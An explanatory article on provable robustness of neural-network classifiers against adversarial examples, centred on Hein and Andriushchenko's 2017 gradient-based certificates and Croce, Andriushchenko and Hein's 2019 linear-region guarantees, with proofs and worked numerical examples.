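# Matthias Hein's group and provable robustness of classifiers: the 2017 and 2019 papers

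## Adversarial examples and robustness guarantees before May 2017

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Two papers from Matthias Hein's research group give methods for proving that no small change to a given input can alter a classifier's decision. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used the gradients of the classifier's output scores; both were then at Saarland University. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, used the geometry of one common type of neural network. By then Hein and Francesco Croce were at the University of Tübingen, while Maksym Andriushchenko was still at Saarland.

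### Adversarial examples and the minimal perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change a classifier's decision. Spammers had been doing this to email filters for years. Research on them in deep learning began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who produced a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled a series of their altered pictures "ostrich".

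They measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 1.64% of ordinary test images. Deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, so testing a network on noisy images is a poor way to predict what errors a deliberate search would find.

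To state the problem exactly, write $f_j(x)$ for the score that the classifier gives to class $j$ on input $x$, and $c$ for the class with the highest score. Both of the Hein group's papers start from the following problem, which goes back to Szegedy and colleagues:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{l \neq c} f_l(x+\delta) \ge f_c(x+\delta), \quad x+\delta \in C.$$

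Here $\delta$ is the change to the input. The first condition requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. The second keeps the changed input within its allowed range $C$; for an image, every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. The solution's size is the minimal perturbation of $x$.

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for the $l_p$-norm, a way of measuring the size of a change:

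$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

With $p=2$ this is ordinary Euclidean length, with $p=1$ it is the sum of the absolute changes, and as $p$ goes to infinity it becomes the largest absolute change. The choice of $p$ makes a big difference in high dimensions. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes by 0.1, the $l_\infty$-norm of the change is 0.1, the $l_2$-norm is 2.8 and the $l_1$-norm is 78.4. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, all three norms equal 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such measure matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, and use these norms largely because earlier work did.

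Each norm has a partner, its dual norm $l_q$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $l_2$-norm is its own dual, and the dual of $l_\infty$ is $l_1$. The two meet in Hölder's inequality,

$$|\langle w, \delta\rangle| \le \|w\|_q\, \|\delta\|_p,$$

which limits how far a change of a given size can move a weighted sum with weights $w$. Nearly every guarantee in both papers rests on it.

### The linear case, and why networks are harder

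For a linear classifier, with scores $f_j(x) = \langle w_j, x\rangle + b_j$, the problem has an exact solution. The margin over a rival class $j$, meaning $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$, is then itself linear in $x$, with weights $w_c - w_j$. A change that brings the margin down to zero has to lower this weighted sum by the whole margin, and by Hölder's inequality its norm must be at least the margin divided by $\|w_c - w_j\|_q$. Some change always attains that value. So if the input may take any value, the minimal perturbation is

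$$\min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_c - w_j\|_q}.$$

A linear classifier with two classes, no offsets and a weight difference of $(3, 4)$ has a margin of $3 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 0.5 = 5$ at the input $(1, 0.5)$. In the $l_2$ norm, the weight difference has length $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, so the distance to the decision boundary is $5/5 = 1$, and the change $(-0.6, -0.8)$ reaches it. In the $l_\infty$ norm, the dual norm of the weight difference is $3 + 4 = 7$, so the distance is $5/7$, about 0.71, and lowering both features by that amount reaches the boundary.

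Both of these changes make the second feature negative. If the features must stay between 0 and 1, the only allowed point where the margin is zero is the origin, and the distances rise to about 1.12 in $l_2$ and 1 in $l_\infty$. Ignoring the allowed range can therefore underestimate the distance but never overestimate it, so a guarantee based on that distance remains valid.

The formula above does not apply directly to neural networks, because they place a nonlinear function between their linear layers. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, t)$, so each unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Fixing every unit in one of these two states makes the network linear, and the formula then applies. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations of states, and the nearest adversarial example may lie under any of them. The problem is also non-convex,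 so gradient descent can settle on an adversarial example that is far from the closest one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Running the network is enough to check a proposed input, but finding one is hard in the worst case because any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, can be translated into such a network.

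### What attacks and certificates each prove

The exact minimal perturbation is usually too hard to compute, so researchers bound it. An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance 0.3, the minimal perturbation is at most 0.3, but the search may have missed a closer one. An attack that finds nothing gives no bound. A certificate is a proven radius around the input within which the decision cannot change, so it gives a lower bound on the minimal perturbation. It holds against every attack, including future ones. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that any successful attack gives an upper bound, while lower bounds are hard to obtain.

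The robust test error is the share of test points that the classifier gets wrong under some allowed change of size at most $\epsilon$. Attacks give a lower bound on this error and certificates give an upper bound, the reverse of their roles in bounding the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose that, out of 100 test images, an attack produces errors on 12 (counting images that were already wrong), and certificates of radius at least $\epsilon$ cover 70 correctly classified ones. The robust test error then lies between 12% and 30%, with 18 images undecided.

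### Defences without guarantees

Most early defences relied on attacks alone. The best-known was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried it, but they had to solve a slow optimisation problem for each example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, introduced a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the training loss's gradient with respect to that pixel. This is the strongest possible attack on a linear function under an $l_\infty$ bound, as in the example above, where both features moved by $5/7$. For a network, it only approximates the strongest attack.

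Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, pointed out that researchers typically trained a network against one attack and then evaluated it with the same attack, which could overstate its robustness. They fine-tuned an MNIST network on examples from the search method of Szegedy and colleagues. The new network had in effect overfitted to that attack, since it was more robust than the original when measured with the same method but not when measured with a different search method that Bastani and colleagues developed.

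For their own search, they held every ReLU in the state it has at the input $x$, which confines the search to a region where the network is linear, and then used linear programming to find the closest adversarial example in that region. The result is a genuine adversarial example, but a closer one may lie outside the region, so this search also gives only an upper bound on the distance to the closest one. Croce and colleagues later used the same regions to obtain lower bounds.

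Defensive distillation was the clearest example of a defense that failed against stronger attacks. The method trains one network, records its output probabilities, and trains a second network to reproduce them in place of the original hard labels. This cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks, each for a different measure of distance, and these succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. The earlier attacks had been too weak to show whether the network was robust, and any robustness figure based on attacks may have the same flaw. Hein and Andriushchenko started from this history, writing that none of the countermeasures then available came with a guarantee.

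### Exact verification with solvers

A separate line of work aimed to prove robustness. The method is to write the network as a set of constraints and add the condition that some input within a given radius of the original receives a different label. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, then checks them all together. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if none exists, the radius is certified. Repeating the check for different radii tightens the upper and lower bounds on the minimal perturbation.

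This approach was hard to scale to large networks. Pulina and Tacchella tried it in 2010, on networks that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes as having fewer than ten neurons. Katz and colleagues wrote that the dedicated tools before theirs could handle at most a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Reluplex, their own solver, went much further. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, by representing each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output. The pair may violate the ReLU relation while the algorithm looks for a solution. Reluplex repairs these violations one at a time, and splits the problem into a unit's two possible states only when five repairs of that unit have failed to settle it. Often, after splits on about a tenth of the units, the bounds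 on the remaining variables were tight enough to fix the states of all the other units.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight simple queries, while Gurobi, the best general-purpose solver in the comparison, answered three. They also tested one network's robustness to $l_\infty$ changes around five inputs. At one input, Reluplex found an adversarial example at radius 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025. At another, it took six seconds to certify a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, to certify 0.1. These networks take only five numbers as input, whereas an MNIST image has 784, and a practical evaluation covers thousands of images.

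In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues handled much larger image classifiers by giving up some generality. Their tool replaces the continuous neighbourhood of an input with a finite grid of changes to selected dimensions and searches the grid exhaustively, layer by layer. On an MNIST network with 600,810 parameters, it could check changes to up to 40 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer all the way through to the output layer. Katz and colleagues objected that such a result holds only if the grid represents the continuous region faithfully, since an adversarial example could lie between grid points. The Oxford group replied, in effect, that pixels are discrete anyway. This is a fair defence for the input but a weaker one for hidden layers, whose values are not discrete. A proof about 40 selected dimensions also falls far short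 of covering every small change to the image.

### Global Lipschitz bounds

The remaining option was to give up exactness and compute a cheap lower bound. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, with respect to the $l_p$-norm, if

$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le L\, \|x-y\|_p \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how steep a function can be. For a differentiable function, the smallest valid $L$ is the largest dual norm of the gradient at any point. Let $g$ be the margin between the predicted class and a rival. If the margin at $x$ is $m$ and $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then no change smaller than $m/L$ can reduce the margin to zero, so $m/L$ is a certificate against that rival. For a linear classifier, $L$ is $\|w_c - w_j\|_q$, and the certificate equals the exact distance to the decision boundary between the two classes.

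Szegedy and colleagues had proposed bounding $L$ for a deep network by multiplying the constants of its layers. In the Euclidean norm, a linear layer stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU never stretches them. For AlexNet, they computed constants of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product is about 793,000, not counting the normalisation layers' own factors. With that constant, a margin of 10 between two scores would certify a Euclidean radius of roughly 0.000009, which is less than the smallest change to the brightness of one pixel.

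Such a number is valid but useless. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that they exist. They suggested penalising the layer constants during training to reduce the bound.

Part of the looseness comes from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. Suppose one layer stretches the horizontal direction by a factor of 10 and shrinks the vertical by the same factor, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every distance unchanged. The problem is more with the computation than with the use of Lipschitz constants. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) showed that classifiers with strong Lipschitz-based guarantees exist, and attributed the limitations to the methods for calculating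 the constant.

Hein and Andriushchenko raised a different objection, which would hold even if one could compute the global constant exactly. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply in the narrow zones between classes. Those sharp zones alone determine its global constant, so the constant gives a poor guarantee even for an input deep inside a flat region. In their theorem, they still divide the margin by the steepness, but they measure the steepness only within a ball around the input.

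## The 2017 guarantee from gradients, and Cross-Lipschitz regularization

Theorem 2.1 of the 2017 paper applies to any classifier whose scores are continuously differentiable functions of the input. The ball of radius $R$ around the input $x$ contains all inputs within $l_p$-distance $R$ of it. For each rival class $j$, Hein and Andriushchenko take the largest gradient norm of the margin inside this ball,

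$$L_j(R) = \max_{\|z-x\|_p \le R}\ \|\nabla (f_c - f_j)(z)\|_q,$$

and call it the local cross-Lipschitz constant. The theorem's certificate is

$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\ \min\Big\{ \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j(R)},\ R \Big\},$$

and no change of norm smaller than $\alpha$ can alter the decision.

The word "cross" refers to the difference between two scores. Subtracting the gradients before taking the norm can give a much larger certificate. Suppose the two scores have gradients $(10, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$ at some point. Both scores are steep, but they rise together, so the gradient of the margin has length 1. Bounding each score separately and adding the two lengths would give about 20, and a certificate about twenty times smaller.

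### The proof

Write $g_j = f_c - f_j$ for the margin over class $j$, and suppose that a change $\delta$ of norm at most $R$ lets class $j$ catch up, so that $g_j(x+\delta) \le 0$. The margin at the changed input equals the margin at $x$ plus everything gained or lost on the straight line between them:

$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g_j(x+t\delta), \delta\rangle\, dt.$$

For the left side to be zero or less, the integral has to cancel the whole of $g_j(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits how much it can cancel:

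$$g_j(x) \le \|\delta\|_p \int_0^1 \|\nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\|_q\, dt.$$

Every point $x + t\delta$ on the line lies in the ball, so the gradient norm under the integral is never more than $L_j(R)$. Therefore $g_j(x) \le \|\delta\|_p\, L_j(R)$, and dividing gives

$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j(R)}.$$

The smallest of these values over all rivals covers every class the decision could change to.

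This argument applies only to changes that stay inside the ball, so the certificate cannot exceed $R$. If $R$ is 0.5, the margin is 1 and the largest slope within the ball is 0.01, the quotient is 100, but the theorem certifies only 0.5 because the classifier's output could change sharply at distance 0.6.

A larger ball raises this ceiling but may include points where the slope is steeper. $L_j(R)$ never decreases as $R$ grows, so the quotient never increases, and the best $R$ is the one at which the two terms are equal. For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, so the certificate reduces to the exact formula given earlier. When the input has a limited range, the maximum need only cover the part of the ball inside that range, which may strengthen the guarantee and never weakens it.

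Weng and colleagues later gave a shorter proof directly from the definition of a Lipschitz constant. Around $x$, the margin stays inside a double cone whose sides have slope $\pm L_j(R)$, so it cannot reach zero before the lower side does.

### A worked example

Take a single input feature $y$ and one rival class, and let the margin be $g(y) = y^2 - 0.25$. At $y = 1$ the margin is 0.75. The slope is $2y$, so within distance $R$ of the input it is at most $2(1+R)$, and the certificate is the largest value of

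$$\min\Big\{\frac{0.75}{2(1+R)},\ R\Big\}.$$

With $R = 0.1$ the quotient is 0.34, but the ball limits the certificate to 0.1. With $R = 1$ the ball no longer limits the certificate, but the quotient is only 0.19. The quotient equals $R$ when $R^2 + R = 0.375$, so $R$ and the certificate are both about 0.29.

The margin reaches zero at $y = 0.5$, a distance of 0.5, so the certificate covers 58% of the true distance. It falls short only because it uses the steepest slope in the ball instead of the slopes along the path to the boundary. The steepest slope, about 2.58, occurs at $y = 1.29$, on the side facing away from the boundary. On the way to the boundary, the slope falls from 2 to 1, with an average of 1.5, and $0.75/1.5$ gives the true distance of 0.5. A global Lipschitz bound certifies nothing here because the slope of $y^2$ grows without limit, which makes the quotient zero.

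### Bounding the gradient in a network with one hidden layer

The largest slope in the ball was easy to find in the example, but finding it for a network is a hard optimisation problem. A certificate needs an upper bound on this slope, because an underestimate would make the certified radius too large. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such bounds only for the Euclidean norm, where $p = q = 2$.

Their network has one layer of $U$ hidden units. Unit $r$ has input weights $u_r$, and $w_{jr}$ is its weight in the score of class $j$:

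$$f_j(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{U} w_{jr}\, \sigma(\langle u_r, x\rangle), \qquad \sigma(t) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha t}).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU that approaches it as $\alpha$ grows (here $\alpha$ controls sharpness and is not the certificate). The theorem requires continuous gradients, but the ReLU's gradient jumps at zero. The softplus has slope $\sigma'(t) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha t})$, which increases continuously from 0 to 1.

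Multiplying out the squared gradient norm of the margin gives a sum over pairs of hidden units,

$$\|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_j(y)\|_2^2 = \sum_{r,m=1}^{U} \beta_{rm}\, \sigma'(\langle u_r, y\rangle)\, \sigma'(\langle u_m, y\rangle),$$

with $\beta_{rm} = (w_{jr}-w_{cr})(w_{jm}-w_{cm})\langle u_r, u_m\rangle$. The coefficients $\beta_{rm}$ do not depend on the input. Only the slopes do, and these are easy to bound: inside the ball, the input to unit $r$ stays within $R\|u_r\|_2$ of its value at $x$, and $\sigma'$ is increasing. So the slope of unit $r$ lies between

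$$s_r^- = \sigma'(\langle u_r,x\rangle - R\|u_r\|_2) \quad\text{and}\quad s_r^+ = \sigma'(\langle u_r,x\rangle + R\|u_r\|_2).$$

Proposition 2.2 uses the high slopes where $\beta_{rm}$ is positive and the low slopes where it is negative:

$$L_j(R) \le \Big[\sum_{r,m=1}^{U} \max\{\beta_{rm},0\}\, s_r^+ s_m^+ + \min\{\beta_{rm},0\}\, s_r^- s_m^-\Big]^{1/2}.$$

This loosens the bound more when units are close to switching on or off. With $\alpha = 10$ and a weight vector of length 1, a unit whose input is 0.5 has a slope between 0.982 and 0.998 throughout a ball of radius 0.1. If its input is 0, the slope can range from 0.27 to 0.73. The formula can also use a unit's highest slope in one term and its lowest in another, although no single point in the ball produces both.

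At $R = 0$ the bound equals the gradient norm at $x$, and it increases with $R$. Hein and Andriushchenko mistakenly describe the bound as "monotonically decreasing in $R$", when it is the quotient of the margin and the bound that decreases. The mistake doesn't affect the method, because their binary search for the best $R$ relies on the quotient decreasing.

### Kernel classifiers and deeper networks

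The paper also treats kernel methods, in which each score is a weighted sum of similarities between the input and the $n$ training points. With the Gaussian kernel $k(x_r, y) = e^{-\gamma\|x_r-y\|_2^2}$, the squared gradient norm is a sum over pairs of training points. Each term contains an inner product $\langle y-x_r, y-x_s\rangle$ and two exponentials. Hein and Andriushchenko computed the exact maximum and minimum of the inner product and of the exponential factor over the ball, then combined them according to the sign of each coefficient.

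They called the result "not very tight", because it bounds the sum term by term. It takes each term's worst case separately, at a different point of the ball, so terms that would largely cancel at any single point no longer do. The 60,000 training images of MNIST give 3.6 billion ordered pairs, so the bound can miss a lot of cancellation. The computation was also so slow that they evaluated the guarantee only for the best parameter setting of each kernel method.

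Depth causes a different problem, because the gradient of a network with several hidden layers is a sum over paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes a product of slopes, one per layer. Two hidden layers of 1,024 units have about a million paths, and the squared norm has about a trillion terms, one for each pair of paths. The slopes in the second layer also depend on what the first layer can output anywhere in the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko wrote that the technique works in principle for any number of layers but that the computation it requires grows rapidly, and they derived no formula for more than one hidden layer.

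Later methods avoid listing paths. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, carry information about the ball from layer to layer and solve a small problem at each, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. They computed valid local bounds for randomly generated networks with up to 70 layers, but only five inputs. On a 30-layer network, their bound fell by many orders of magnitude as they shrank the ball's radius from 5 to 1/3125. At the smallest radius it was close to the gradient norm at the centre, and no valid bound can be lower than that norm.

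### Cross-Lipschitz regularization

The certificate is large when the margin is large and its gradient is small near the input. Ordinary training already takes care of the margin. The cross-entropy loss that Hein and Andriushchenko used can be written as

$$L(y, f(x)) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k\neq y} e^{f_k(x) - f_y(x)}\Big),$$

where $y$ is now the correct class, and it falls as the correct score pulls ahead of the others. To control the gradient, they added a penalty over the $n$ training points and all pairs of the $K$ classes:

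$$\Omega(f) = \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{l<m}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla (f_l - f_m)(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

Training then minimises the average loss plus $\lambda\,\Omega(f)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adding the same function to every score changes neither part of this objective nor any decision, since these depend only on differences between scores. A penalty on each score's own gradient would change, and would push the network to flatten a shared component that has no effect on its robustness. Hein and Andriushchenko contrasted their regularizer with Parseval networks, a method from the same year that holds the global Lipschitz constant below one.

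For kernel methods, the penalty is convex in the trained weights, so the whole training problem is convex and an optimiser can find its global minimum. The penalty also applies to neural networks of any depth. Hein and Andriushchenko's code repository, *cross-lipschitz*, implements it in only about ten lines because standard software computes the gradients automatically.

The penalty is still only a proxy for the quantity in the theorem. It averages over pairs of classes, while the certificate depends on the competing class that gives the smallest bound, and it measures the gradient only at the training points, not in a ball around them. For example, the margin $g(y) = 1 - 10{,}000\,y^2$ has zero gradient at a training point $y = 0$, so it adds nothing to the penalty, yet it falls to zero at a distance of 0.01. Hein and Andriushchenko's claim that minimising the objective "automatically enforces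 robustness" is too strong.

The failure in this artificial example also occurs in practice. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, observed that defences which minimise the gradient at the training points tend to create sharp curvature nearby. This misleads attacks that rely on the gradient at the input, so the network looks more robust than it is. They were describing such defences in general and did not test Cross-Lipschitz regularization. Their own method uses the same integral and Hölder step, but trains against a bound on the gradient over the whole neighbourhood.

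### The experiments

Hein and Andriushchenko built an attack to get upper bounds on the minimal perturbation. It replaces the scores with their linear approximation at $x$ and finds the smallest change that closes the gap between scores while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This takes $O(d\log d)$ time for $d$ pixels because the slowest step is a sort. Since the real scores are not linear, a binary search over the size of the gap then places the altered image on the actual decision boundary.

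This attack uses the gradient at the input, which Cross-Lipschitz regularization makes small at the training points. Its distances are valid upper bounds for every network, but unlike the certificates, they may make networks trained with the penalty look more robust than they are.

#### Kernel methods on MNIST

With the standard kernel penalty, the test error was 1.48%, the average attack distance 1.91 and the average certificate 0.058. Cross-Lipschitz regularization gave a slightly lower error of 1.44% and a much larger attack distance of 3.12, but a smaller certificate, 0.045. Without regularization, the figures were 2.23%, 2.39 and 0.037.

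The classifier with the largest certificate was also the easiest to attack. With Cross-Lipschitz regularization, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 70, and the true average distance could lie almost anywhere between them. The paper attributes the weak guarantees to the loose kernel bound. That is plausible, but it leaves the attack results as the only evidence of improved robustness for kernel methods.

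#### Local and global constants

The neural networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units with $\alpha = 10$. To measure the benefit of the local constant, Hein and Andriushchenko also computed certificates from a global constant, $\|w_c - w_j\|_2$ times the largest singular value of the input weight matrix. The table gives the average ratio of the global certificate to the local one on test images, so a lower ratio means a greater advantage for the local constant.

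| Training data | No regularization | Dropout | Weight decay | Cross-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay penalises large weights. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The lowest ratio, 0.13, is the basis for the paper's claim that local guarantees are "up to eight times better". The highest, 0.69, corresponds to an improvement of less than 50%. On MNIST, the Cross-Lipschitz network gained the most from the local constant, nearly fivefold, as expected if training had flattened it around the data and left it steeper elsewhere.

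This gain requires more computation, because the local constant has to be bounded again for every input, while the global one is computed only once per pair of classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on deep-learning theory, presents the margin-over-Lipschitz certificate as a standard proposition and describes the same trade-off.

#### Accuracy and robustness

Hein and Andriushchenko compared weight decay, dropout and Cross-Lipschitz regularization on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign benchmark. For each method they tried two learning rates and four regularization strengths. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they trained on the plain images, with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the training images), and with adversarial training.

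The results were clearest on MNIST. Cross-Lipschitz networks had larger attack distances and larger certificates, with similar or better test error, and the certificates were not too far below the attack distances. Data augmentation did not make the networks more robust, which surprised Hein and Andriushchenko. Adversarial training increased both the attack distances and the certificates, even though it provides no certificates itself.

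They illustrated the effect with one test image, a handwritten 1. Their attack needed a change of Euclidean norm 1.2 for the network trained with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with Cross-Lipschitz regularization. The altered images for weight decay and dropout are still plainly a 1, although the networks classify them as an 8 and a 7. The image for the Cross-Lipschitz network looks like something between a 1 and an 8, so classifying it as an 8 is defensible. The kernel classifiers differed in the same way, with norms of 1.2 under the standard penalty and 3.5 under Cross-Lipschitz regularization. This is a single example, and according to the repository's notes, the effect is less convincing for more abstract classes such as stop signs.

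On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, the Cross-Lipschitz networks did well on test error and attack distance, but their certificates were not significantly better than those of the other networks. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that a network with one hidden layer is too simple for these images and that its poor accuracy hid any benefit. On the traffic signs, dropout gave better accuracy than Cross-Lipschitz regularization.

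Hein and Andriushchenko originally claimed in the abstract that their method increased robustness "without any loss in prediction performance". In the revised arXiv version they changed this to "no or small loss", which fits the traffic-sign result better. The published paper has the new wording, but the conference's web page for the paper still has the old one.

Hein and Andriushchenko's released code can also train residual networks, which are deep networks with shortcuts that skip some layers, and measure attack distances for them. Proposition 2.2 covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it gives no certificate to compare with those distances. In the published paper, they named tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

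## The 2018–2019 guarantee from linear regions, and the maximum margin regularizer

By the end of 2018, other groups had obtained guarantees for networks with several hidden layers. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, introduced a method that later papers call KW. It computes lower and upper bounds on the input to every ReLU over all allowed changes. If both bounds have the same sign, the unit is linear between them and needs no approximation. Otherwise, KW replaces the graph of the ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. The worst margin is then the solution of a linear program, and one backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a lower bound on it. KW training minimises the loss at that bound. For $l_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1 on MNIST, it produced a network with a certified robust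 error of 5.82%, when the only other bound was about 35%. The amount of computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units, until Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, made it linear by using random projections to estimate the terms that took the most computation.

Exact verification also became much faster. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, described the network by linear constraints, with a binary variable for each ReLU that could be either active or inactive. Their solver was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. Its running time depends more on the number of these unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network. Two MNIST networks, each with 4,804 ReLUs, had on average 121 and 546 unstable ones and took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image, respectively.

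In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) therefore penalised unstable units during training. This made verification on MNIST 4 to 13 times faster and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Hein's group had meanwhile built an attack that searches the regions where a ReLU network is linear. The attack, described in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018), looks for the closest adversarial example first in the region that contains the input, as Bastani and colleagues had done, and then in regions around randomly chosen points. On two small networks and 50 MNIST images, it found the exact minimal perturbation every time. The 2019 paper also uses the region that contains the input to get lower bounds.

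### The region around an input

Take a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers, weight matrices $W^{(l)}$ and offsets $b^{(l)}$. Running it on an input $x$ shows which hidden units are on, meaning that their input is positive, and which are off. Let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. As long as no unit changes state, multiplying by $\Sigma^{(l)}$ has the same effect as applying the ReLUs. The values that enter layer $l$'s ReLUs are then an affine function of the input, $f^{(l)}(z) = V^{(l)}z + a^{(l)}$, with $V^{(1)} = W^{(1)}$, $a^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$ and

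$$V^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)}\Sigma^{(l)}V^{(l)}, \qquad a^{(l+1)} = W^{(l+1)}\Sigma^{(l)}a^{(l)} + b^{(l+1)}.$$

The forward pass that computes the scores can also build these matrices, with what Croce and Hein call slightly increased overhead. Layer $L+1$ is the output layer, so $V^{(L+1)}$ and $a^{(L+1)}$ give the scores.

Unit $j$ of layer $l$ changes state at the hyperplane $\langle V^{(l)}_j, z\rangle + a^{(l)}_j = 0$, where $V^{(l)}_j$ is the $j$-th row of $V^{(l)}$, and keeps its state on the side that contains $x$. The linear region $Q(x)$ is the set of inputs that lie on the same side as $x$ of every hidden unit's hyperplane.

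### Two distances and a theorem

Croce and colleagues compute two distances, both with the formula for linear classifiers. The distance from $x$ to the edge of its region is

$$d_B(x) = \min_{l,\,j}\ \frac{|f^{(l)}_j(x)|}{\|V^{(l)}_j\|_q}, \qquad l = 1,\dots,L.$$

The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary of its affine function, with $c$ the predicted class, is

$$d_D(x) = \min_{s\neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|V^{(L+1)}_c - V^{(L+1)}_s\|_q}.$$

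That boundary may lie outside $Q(x)$, where the network no longer follows this affine function. Theorem 3.1 therefore has two cases:

- If $d_B(x) \le d_D(x)$, then $d_B(x)$ is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation.
- If $d_D(x) \le d_B(x)$, then $d_D(x)$ is exactly the minimal perturbation.

A change smaller than both distances cannot reach any of the hyperplanes, so every unit keeps its state and the network still equals its affine function. Such a change also cannot alter that function's decision. The smaller of the two distances is therefore always a certificate, which proves the case $d_B \le d_D$.

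When $d_D \le d_B$, it remains to find a change of size $d_D$ that reaches the network's decision boundary. The affine function's decision boundary has a point at this distance from $x$. Because $d_D \le d_B$, the point lies in $Q(x)$ or on its edge, where the network and the affine function have the same scores, so the network's decision is tied there too.

The same certificate follows from the 2017 theorem with a ball of radius $d_B$. The gradient of the margin is constant inside this ball, so the local cross-Lipschitz constant is $\|V^{(L+1)}_c - V^{(L+1)}_s\|_q$. Computing it requires no loose bound over pairs of units and works for any number of layers. But the ball cannot extend past the nearest point where a hidden unit changes state, even if that unit barely affects the scores.

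### A worked example

Take two input features and the scores $f_1(x) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$ and $f_2(x) = 1$, and measure distances in $l_2$. At $(2, 0.5)$ both units are on, and the margin is $2.5 - 1 = 1.5$. In this linear region, the margin is the affine function $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, whose gradient $(1, 1)$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so $d_D = 1.5/\sqrt{2}$, about 1.06. The nearest edge of the region is the line $x_2 = 0$, so $d_B = 0.5$.

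The theorem certifies a radius of 0.5. The affine function's nearest boundary point is $(1.25, -0.25)$, but the second unit is off there and the true score is 1.25, so the decision has not changed. The nearest point on the network's actual boundary is $(1, 0)$, at a distance of about 1.12, more than twice the certified radius.

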